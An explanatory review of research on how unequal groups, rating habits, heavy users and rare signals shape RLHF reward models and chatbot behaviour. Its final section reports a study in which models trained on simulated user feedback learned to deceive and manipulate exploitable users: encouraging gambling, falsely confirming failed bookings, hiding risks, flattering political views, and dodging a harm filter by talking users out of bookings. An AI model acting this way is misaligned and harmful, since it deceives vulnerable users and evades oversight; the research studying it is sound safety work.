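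In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much demographic characteristics explain people's disagreement about the same text in three datasets. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in one dataset, 2.6% in another and 1.7% in the third. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. The remaining variation includes personal taste, attitudes that demographics don't capture, and a single rater's inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

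### Why a small share of variation can mean a large gap

A figure as small as 6.2% can correspond to a large difference between group averages. Suppose two groups of equal size vote on whether an answer is offensive, and 62.5% of one group says yes compared with 37.5% of the other. The gap is 25 points, but group membership explains only 6.25% of the variation in votes because both groups contain many people on each side. By the same arithmetic, 1.7% corresponds to a gap of about 13 points.

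This gap is hard to see when comparing individuals. If a researcher picks one person from each group, the two will vote the same way 47% of the time. In another 14% of pairs, only the person from the less offended group will find the answer offensive. The expected pattern, in which only the person from the more offended group does, appears in just 39% of pairs.

Group differences are easier to detect in averages than in single ratings. Wang and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's group differs from that, and an individual remainder. Averaging over n people from the same group divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the group's difference intact. In the example, the 25-point gap is about half the standard deviation of a single vote but five times the standard deviation of an average of 100 votes.

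The team found the same pattern when they asked language models to predict ratings. Telling a model the rater's demographics raised its accuracy on individual ratings only from 58.7% to 58.9%, but it cut the squared error of the model's predicted averages by 13% for demographic groups and by 31% for the whole population. Some of that improvement came from better estimates of the general reaction to a text, rather than from differences between groups.

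Demographic data is of little use to a developer tailoring a chatbot to individual users once those users' own ratings are available. It matters more when a developer trains one model on everyone's feedback, because demographic skew can shift the average ratings even when group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's ratings.

### Gaps on particular topics

Averages can also hide gaps between groups that differ only on some topics. Suppose two groups give the same ratings to 90% of a chatbot's answers and differ by 30 points on the other 10%. If the same group always rates the disputed answers higher, the average gap is 3 points. If each group rates half of them higher, the average gap is zero, but each group would still be served worse if the other supplied most of the feedback.

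Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed ratings of harmful language while accounting for each rater's personal tendency to score high or low. In one dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments rated by 262 people, no demographic characteristic had a clear overall effect. But hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women responded differently to comments that named individuals. A second dataset, on hate speech, also showed no clear overall effect of who the rater was.

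An earlier analysis of the Reddit data by other researchers reported demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues think their results may differ because they accounted for each rater's personal tendencies. Each person rated about 50 comments, so without that adjustment, one harsh 60-year-old counts as 50 pieces of evidence about 60-year-olds. Lerner and colleagues' regression also appears to treat each rater's 20 judgements as independent, which would make their results look more certain than they are. However, Maurer and colleagues could have missed modest differences, because they had only 262 people and used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero.

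A strong group difference can coexist with broad agreement, as *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) shows for labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and age and gender made no significant difference. Yet the odds of a rater from Africa calling a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those for the comparison group. The gap in percentages is concentrated in borderline cases. If 50% of the comparison group called a tweet sexist, about 6% of African raters would, but if 99.9% did, about 98% of African raters would too.

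Whether groups' ratings differ also depends on the answers they are shown. If a chatbot produces two nearly identical answers, even people with opposed values have nothing to disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the ratings can't show that difference.

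To test how common this is, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers had selected some of these answers to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality was a poor predictor of which answers an individual preferred.

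Language models' answers varied much less. Across 21 models, an average of only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer expressing traditional values. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four answers with diverse values. Ordinary feedback may therefore show small gaps between groups partly because the models' answers are so alike.

### Preference or rating habit?

Two groups can give the same answer different scores even when they agree on how good it is. Some people rarely use the ends of a scale, and others rarely use the middle. Some downvote anything imperfect, and others downvote only serious failures. If such habits are more common in one group, they can look like a difference in preference.

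Take two groups that rate two answers on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Generous raters | 90 | 80 |
| Strict raters | 60 | 50 |

The strict raters' scores are 30 points lower, but both groups prefer A by the same margin, so they would look identical in a pairwise vote. The lower scores alone could suggest that the chatbot serves the strict raters badly.

Habits can also change which answer wins:

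| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the whole scale | 90 | 50 |
| People who stay near the middle | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 60 |

If the groups are equal in size, a vote would be tied, but averaging the scores gives A a clear win because the people who use the whole scale have four times as much effect on the gap. They may feel more strongly, or they may just move the slider further. The scores alone don't show which is true.

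Converting scores into wins and losses reduces the effect of such habits. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's models by wins and losses, and acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. But the conversion also discards how much better one answer was. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the same ratings collapsed into two categories.

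Maurer and colleagues allowed for each person's tendency to score high or low, which keeps a few unusually strict individuals from being mistaken for a group difference. But if a whole group tends to be stricter, that will still appear in the statistical model as a group difference, and the results can't show whether the group likes the answers less or just habitually gives lower scores.

Comparing scores across several questions can help identify rating habits, because a habit should affect all of them. In Ali and colleagues' study, Black participants gave higher scores for sensitivity and emotional awareness, but not significantly higher scores for toxicity or helpfulness. A general tendency to agree with statements would have raised those scores too. Men gave lower scores for toxicity and bias but not for helpfulness, so a habit of giving low scores is an unlikely explanation. However,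 the study could have missed smaller differences on the other questions.

In the HUMAINE results, people aged 55 and over declared an overall tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. On task performance, the figures were 39% and 32%. But on communication style, all age groups had similar tie rates, between 17% and 20%, so older people weren't simply choosing "tie" more often on everything. They may have found it harder to tell which model did the task better, or cared less about the differences that younger people noticed.

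Rating habits that differ between countries could be a particular problem because country often correlates with language. A reward model can favour the topics of people who click thumbs-up more often, and it could similarly give lower scores to answers in a language whose speakers click thumbs-down more readily. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured rating habits by country. The very low rate of sexism labels from African raters could reflect a different view of sexism, a different reading of the text, or more reluctance to apply the label.

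## What does a model learn when unequal groups are pooled?

Developers usually pool feedback, combining everyone's ratings into one dataset and fitting one score to it. Each group then influences the score in proportion to how many ratings it supplied, regardless of its share of the target population.

Suppose a chatbot can answer in two styles, X and Y, and users vote between them:

| | Share of votes | Picks X | Adds to X's total |
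|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 70% of the time | 56 points |
| Group B | 20% | 10% of the time | 2 points |
| Pooled | 100% | 58% of the time | 58 points |

X wins the pooled vote with 58%. If the groups are equal in size in the target population, X should get 40% (the average of 70% and 10%) and lose. The groups' shares are the same as in the earlier approval example, but the groups disagree three times as much, so the error is 18 points instead of 6. That is enough to reverse the result. X leads when group A casts more than two-thirds of the votes.

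Collecting more votes from the same mix of people doesn't correct the skew. With 100 votes, the margin of error around 58% is about 10 points. With a million, it is about 0.1 points, so the developer becomes more certain of a result that is wrong for the target population.

Pooling also hides the disagreement. The total would still be 58% if everyone were nearly indifferent, picking X 58% of the time. In both cases the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 in favour of X. Fitting the groups separately would give a gap of 0.85 in favour of X for group A and 2.20 in favour of Y for group B, so the pooled score describes neither group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem "hidden context" because something that affects people's ratings, such as their group, is missing from the reward model's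 input.

### How training widens the lead

A lead of 58% to 42% in the votes can become a much larger lead in what the chatbot writes. Training balances the score against the penalty for departing from the starting model, which the developer multiplies by a number called beta. If the starting model uses X and Y equally often, the best possible result of training is:

odds of X over Y = exp(score gap / beta)

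A small beta penalizes departures from the reference model only lightly, so the scores change the model more. The table shows how often the model would use X if trained on the skewed votes and if trained on votes drawn equally from the two groups.

| Beta | Skewed votes (58% for X) | Equal shares (40% for X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% |
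| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.03% |

At a beta of 1, the skew changes the chatbot's behaviour by 18 points, the same amount as it changed the vote, but at a beta of 0.1 it changes the behaviour by 94 points.

Developers typically use the lower values of beta, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper proves a general version of the formula and gives the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model would give that answer 99.9999% of the time. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on votes without a separate reward model.

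Whether this magnification does harm depends on why people disagree. If 70% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question and the rest make mistakes, a chatbot that is right more than 70% of the time is an improvement. In the public dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error. Magnifying the majority's choice removes such errors, much as a majority vote does. But the same training will almost eliminate a style that 42% of voters preferred, because pooled votes don't distinguish errors from tastes.

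### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model virtually ignores a minority's preference. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the model scores best by always giving the top-scoring answer, whether 51% or 99% of people preferred it. The usual penalty reduces this effect, but the model's output matches the split in votes only if the penalty's weight, beta, is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

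The second condition matters because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. If the starting model used X 10% of the time, then at a beta of 1 the trained model would use X 13% of the time, although 58% of voters chose it. If the starting model used X 1% of the time, the trained model would use it 1.4% of the time. Collapse can therefore suppress a majority's preference too, if the starting model rarely wrote what the majority likes.

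To see how lopsided starting models are, the team had one based on Llama-2-7B write two answers to each prompt. The model often gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may explain this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each extra token has a probability of one-half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. However, this comparison concerns two particular texts. A style includes a vast number of possible texts, so a model can use a style often even if it gives one text in that style a tiny probability.

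The mathematical result also assumes that the language model can represent any mix of answers and that training finds the best one. But developers often stop training early, which reduces the bias without removing its cause. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models are imperfect, and that a beta other than 1 may partly correct their scores. In that case, they say, the effect of beta would be relatively minor. The percentages in the table above are therefore limits that training moves towards, and no one has measured them in a deployed chatbot.

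Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. The bonus for an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it shrinks as the model uses that answer more. Training settles where the score plus the bonus is equal for X and Y, which happens when the log of the odds equals the score gap. In the example, the model would use X 58% of the time, matching its share of the vote. The team wants this only for prompts with no single correct answer.

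When applied directly, the method produced nonsense, including one answer that repeated the word "thank" over and over. Almost all possible sequences of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model's scores for them were not low enough to rule them out. Perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard training. The team therefore limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

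This version brought the models' preferences closer to those of the reward model. At each model's most favourable settings, the measured divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its answers more than doubled in length. Its output also became less varied by the team's own measure, even though the method is based on a bonus for variety.

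Slocum and colleagues propose a more adjustable remedy. They split the usual penalty into two parts that a developer can set separately, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the right settings, the output would match the votes. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, quality fell as variety increased, so the best results came from a compromise between those settings and standard training.

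Both remedies address the magnification but not the skew. A model that perfectly matched the pooled votes would use X 58% of the time, whereas one that matched the target population's votes would use it 40% of the time.

### Three or more answers

With two styles, the pooled score follows the vote. With three, it can rank first a style that would lose a direct vote. Suppose the chatbot can also answer in style Z, and that of 100 voters, 58 rank the styles X, Y, Z and 42 rank them Y, Z, X. Each row shows how often a style beats the others:

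| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Y | 42% | – | 100% | 71% |
| Z | 42% | 0% | – | 21% |

X would win a direct vote against either rival, but Y has the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry score ranks answers by this average, known as the Borda count. In the example, the best-fitting scores put Y about 0.4 above X, so the reward model would predict that 60% of people choose Y over X, when 58% chose X.

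*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking answers by score produces the same order as ranking them by average win rate (the Borda count). Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, rivals drawn from the same pool for every answer, and a score for each answer that can move freely. A real reward model sees few comparisons per prompt and estimates the rest from similar cases, so its ranking may differ from the Borda count.

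The Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject. This can protect a minority. In the example, the pooled score favours Y, which most of group B wants, though group B cast only a fifth of the votes. The standard criticism is that the rule also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The ranking also depends on which answers people compare. Y comes first only because everyone prefers it to Z, a style that is nobody's favourite. If the set had contained five nearly identical versions of X along with Y and Z, each version of X would have averaged 52.7% and Y 51.7%, so the versions of X would have come first even though no voter's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-duplicates especially likely in this setting, because a language model writes the candidate answers and tends to produce many variants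 of the same few.

Voters can also exploit the rule. If the 58 supporters of X pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall from 71% to 42% and X would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, the pooled score then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. X would come first in the example. But the preferences of the 42 people who preferred Y to X would be discarded before training began, because the training data for that pair would record only that X won.

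### Strength of preference

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, the chatbot will learn to mention the grant less, even though the other 20% may depend on it to afford college.

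Suppose that reading about the grant lowers each high-income student's benefit by 1 point and raises each low-income student's by 20. The average gain is 3.2 points, but the vote is four to one against. Correcting the skew might not change the result. If low-income students made up 40% of the votes, they would still lose, even though the average gain would rise to 7.4 points.

With more than two answers, the Borda count replaces each person's opinion of an answer with a percentile, the share of the other answers that this person likes less. An answer that one person badly needs and an answer that another person only slightly prefers receive the same score if each is that person's first choice.

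The team checked this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Half of the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value. The Borda count ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 equal to one that everyone values at 0.4.

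Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores do rank answers by their average value when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as when all the disagreement is random error. Opposed groups don't meet that condition, because their disagreement is concentrated on particular answers. The team also proves that no method can always recover the average value from votes alone, however many there are. A developer who wants to account for strength of preference therefore has to ask about it, for instance with a rating scale, and the rating habits described earlier would then affect the results.

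Ignoring how strongly people feel also has advantages. A system that gave full weight to strong feelings would favour whoever held, or claimed to hold, the most extreme views.

### Why equal participation isn't enough

If the developer in the example recruited more people from group B until each group cast half of the votes, Y would win with 60%. That would correct the reversal, but one model would still be serving two groups that want different things. The table shows how often people would get the style they prefer under different policies, assuming the groups are equal in size:

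| What the chatbot does | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses X | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Always uses Y | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Uses X 40% of the time, at random | 46% | 58% | 52% |
| Uses X for group A and Y for group B | 70% | 90% | 80% |

With equal participation and a low beta, the chatbot would almost always use Y. This serves more people than always using X, but group A gets its preferred style only 30% of the time. Matching the votes, as preference matching aims to do, narrows the gap between the groups from 60 points to 12 but lowers overall satisfaction from 60% to 52%. Only the last policy does well for both groups, and a single score can't produce it because it ranks X and Y in the same order for everyone.

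*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates such a case with 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group mostly prefers concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The groups participate equally, but no single answer length suits all three. The paper proposes keeping the groups' preferences separate while learning the rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two other group-aware training objectives by their scores for minority and majority groups.

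There is less evidence from real people. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and had three of them judge whether each of a prompt's three answers was acceptable. A question can have two defensible answers. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed in its wider form. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of their judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would have discarded the other acceptable answers.

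But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If every judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. So the result shows that many prompts have several acceptable answers, but it isn't evidence that different groups accepted different ones. If most people find two answers acceptable, choosing either does little harm. A single score fails badly only where people reject each other's preferred answers, as groups A and B do.

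### Measured gaps in reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on reward models, using a public dataset in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for the pooled model. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model agreed with raters about helpfulness 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model. The groups differed in their instructions rather than their demographics, but the problem was the same because the pooled model had no information about which kind of rater had made each judgment.

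The broadest demographic study is by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They tested nine publicly available reward models on PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset. For each pair of answers that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model preferred the same one. The table shows the difference in agreement between the best-served and worst-served group:

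| Characteristic | Gap across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |

Most of the models showed no clear difference by gender or education. The large gaps for religion need some caution, because the difference between the highest and lowest of many groups tends to be large by chance when some groups are small. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. The tests, like Lerner and colleagues' regression, also appear to treat all of a person's ratings as independent.

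Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because some regions supply more raters than others, but their study doesn't test this, since they didn't vary who rated the training data. A group could also have lower agreement because its members asked about more contentious subjects or rated less consistently. Ali and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the raters themselves cause differences, because they tuned each model on the ratings of a single group.

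Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and had reward models score the answers. Answers written as if by Americans scored 0.80 higher on average than those written as if by Latin Americans. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would mean a 69% chance of being preferred in a pairwise comparison. Non-religious answers scored higher than those for any religion. However, GPT-4o wrote all of these answers, so the scores may reflect its stereotypes of each group or how fluently it imitated them. They don't show how the reward models would score answers from real members of those groups.

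To narrow the gaps, the team fine-tuned two reward models to give more equal scores to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for changing each model too much. The gap in agreement, averaged over all the characteristics, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. The fine-tuning also made both models worse at their main task. The second model's score on a standard test fell from 91.6 to 81.8 for ordinary chat and from 94.5 to 86.1 for reasoning.

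Narrower gaps between groups don't necessarily mean that anyone is better served. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally and be useless, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may now agree less with some of the groups it had served well. They also chose the best version by its results on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They didn't train a chatbot with the repaired reward model, so it is unknown whether one would treat people more equally.

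### Do group preferences spread to other topics?

A model trained on one group's ratings might also pick up that group's opinions on subjects the ratings never covered. Researchers at Stanford tested this by training four copies of a small, half-billion-parameter language model, one each on ratings by PRISM participants from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of answers. They used only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial issues. They then gave the models questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with those of people in each country.

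Models trained on one country's ratings were not reliably closer to that country's opinions than to those of other countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country's opinions than to those of the other three countries on average, while the Chilean and Mexican models were 0.03 and 0.02 further away. All four differences were within the margin of error. Every model, including those trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings, was closest to American and British opinion. The original model may have learned this tendency from its training text, with a few hundred ratings doing little to change it.

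The American and British models differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and a somewhat wider vocabulary, and the British one asked more questions. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features of the text, and about one would be expected by chance. A classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

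The experiment was small, so it can't rule out transfer in a larger model trained on millions of ratings. The survey comparison for Chile and Mexico also used fewer questions, which made any effect there harder to detect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a modest amount of everyday feedback from one country will shift a model's politics towards that country.

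## How can a few users or ratings decide the outcome?

Pooling ratings gives large groups of raters more influence than small ones, and it also gives some individuals more influence than others. A few people can outweigh everyone else even if the raters as a whole match the target population in age, gender and country. They may give far more ratings than others, give extreme scores, or give a kind of feedback so rare that training has to amplify it. They may also reward bad behaviour that the model then learns to show only to people like them.

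### Volume

Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's answers. Most of them give one rating each, but 10 people give 200 each and are much harder to please:

| | 990 occasional raters | 10 heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Thumbs-up | 594 | 400 | 994 |
| Approval | 60% | 20% | 33% |

Approval is 33% if the developer counts every rating equally, but about 60% if the developer averages each person's approval rate. The results differ because the heavy users are 1% of the raters but supply 67% of the ratings. Even with only two heavy users alongside the other 990 users, approval would fall below half if every rating counted equally.

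Which average is more useful depends on why the ten heavy users give so many ratings. The average per person shows how satisfied people are, while the average per rating shows how often the rated answers were satisfactory. The average per rating may be more useful if the heavy users also send two-thirds of all messages. If they just click more readily than other people, the 33% doesn't represent the users or the answers as a whole.

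A reward model trained on all 2,990 ratings will reflect the lower figure. How far the effect spreads depends on what the heavy users talk about. If all ten use the chatbot to write Welsh poetry, the reward model may learn to give low scores to Welsh poetry but not to other subjects. If their conversations resemble everyone else's, their standards will affect the scores for answers to all users. Their low ratings may also be right, since someone who has rated 200 answers may notice faults that a newcomer would miss.

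There is little public evidence on how unevenly people use feedback buttons. In the Google study, at most a third of the developers supplied all the ratings, but the published figures don't show how many each person gave. *LLM Hypnosis* shows that even a single user's feedback can shift a model's behaviour for everyone.

### Extreme scores

One rating can also matter because of its value. Suppose 20 people score two answers from 0 to 100:

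| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 19 people | 62 | 60 |
| One person | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 58.9 | 62 |
| Median | 62 | 60 |

Nineteen of the 20 people prefer A, so A would win a pairwise vote. A also has the higher median (the middle score when all the scores are in order), but B has the higher average. The one person who prefers B would affect the average less in a larger sample, because one score on this scale can shift an average of n scores by at most 100/n points.

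Pairwise votes limit how much one person can do with a single rating, but an unexpected vote still has more effect than an expected one. If a Bradley–Terry model gives A a 99% chance of winning, a vote for B has 99 times the effect of a vote for A. With many votes, this doesn't distort the result, because 99 votes for A balance one for B, which is how the model arrives at 99%. But if an unusual prompt gets only one vote and that vote is a mistake, no other votes on the prompt offset it.

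Measures of behaviour often have no upper limit. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot's current version and send 10 messages each. Another 1,000 try a candidate version, and 999 of them send 9 messages each while one sends 3,000. The candidate's average is about 12 messages, so it appears to raise use by 20%, although all but one of its users sent fewer messages than users of the current version. Meta's "depth" measure of engagement could mislead in this way unless analysts limit the effect of very heavy users.

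### Rare signals: Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues found that these reactions clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The team chose them as a training signal because their meaning was clear, there were enough of them, and they were more strongly associated with users staying active than thumbs-up ratings were.

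Only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages would have a Love reaction, so a reward model could be 99.9% accurate by always predicting that there won't be one. The team therefore raised the share of training examples with a Love reaction to 10%.

This upsampling multiplies every answer's odds of a Love reaction by about 111. In principle, that leaves the order of the answers unchanged but widens the gaps between their predicted probabilities. Two answers with real chances of 0.1% and 0.2% would get predictions of about 10% and 18%. So upsampling gave the reward model enough examples to learn an emotional slant that was already in the data.

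The reward model learned to predict Love reactions well. It scored an answer that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

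The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the Love score. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
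| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on helpfulness. If these are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons for helpfulness. The paper describes the drop as 16%, but a percentage change means little for scores like these because only the differences between them matter.

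The 28% rise in Love reactions also amounts to only about 280 more per million replies, from 1,000 to 1,280. At the rates in the table, replies containing "bye" would rise from 7,200 to 28,000 per million, which is about 74 more of these replies for each additional Love reaction.

The reward model had learned a real pattern, since messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. But people were sending hearts at the end of conversations they had enjoyed, and saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation enjoyable. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from the moderate version and thought it struck a healthy balance, although its use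 of "bye" had nearly tripled.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where they were already common. People who wanted a recipe or a spreadsheet formula got the same retrained model. About 999 in 1,000 messages received no love reaction, so the signal couldn't show whether these people liked the new tone, disliked it or didn't notice.

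A rare signal can also influence a product that isn't trained on it. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to block the release of new versions that would reduce Love reactions, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that using the reward model alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

The study shows that Love reactions came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, but it doesn't break them down by user, so they could have come from many people who each sent one or from a few who sent many. If a few people sent many, the team's significance test would overstate the certainty of the results, because it treats every prompt as independent.

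### Behaviour aimed at a susceptible minority

In the cases so far, a minority changes how a model treats everyone. If a conversation reveals what kind of person is asking, a model can instead learn to treat the minority differently. A chatbot could then serve both groups well by using a different style for each, but this ability becomes dangerous when some people give high ratings to answers that harm them.

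In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In most experiments, a second copy of that model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

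At first, all the simulated users were exploitable, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Encourage habits such as gambling and drug use |
| Booking travel or events | Tell users that a failed booking had gone through |
| Advice on trying something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
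| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

Not everyone who seeks help with a gambling habit wants encouragement to gamble, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. Background notes described the exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share was even smaller.

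An invented example shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8:

| What the model does | Exploitable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only exploitable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

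If the model had to treat all users alike, the majority's ratings would protect the exploitable minority. Once it can tell the two groups apart, it can raise its average rating slightly by encouraging the exploitable users, without lowering the ratings it gets from everyone else. Training on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations may strengthen the effect. If exploitable users accounted for 2% of conversations, and all of those conversations were in the highest-rated sixteenth, they would make up 32% of the positive examples.

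The cue that identifies exploitable users can be arbitrary. In another experiment, half the users were exploitable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have prompted the model to be more careful. Removing clues about vulnerability might therefore not prevent targeting if something else in the conversation correlates with how a user gives ratings.

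A model with weaker clues about which users are exploitable can also harm people outside that minority. When exploitable and other users had identical notes and opening messages, the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of conversations with other users.

### Attempts to prevent the targeting

One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

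The other remedy was to have a separate language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful, and users might be less likely to notice it.

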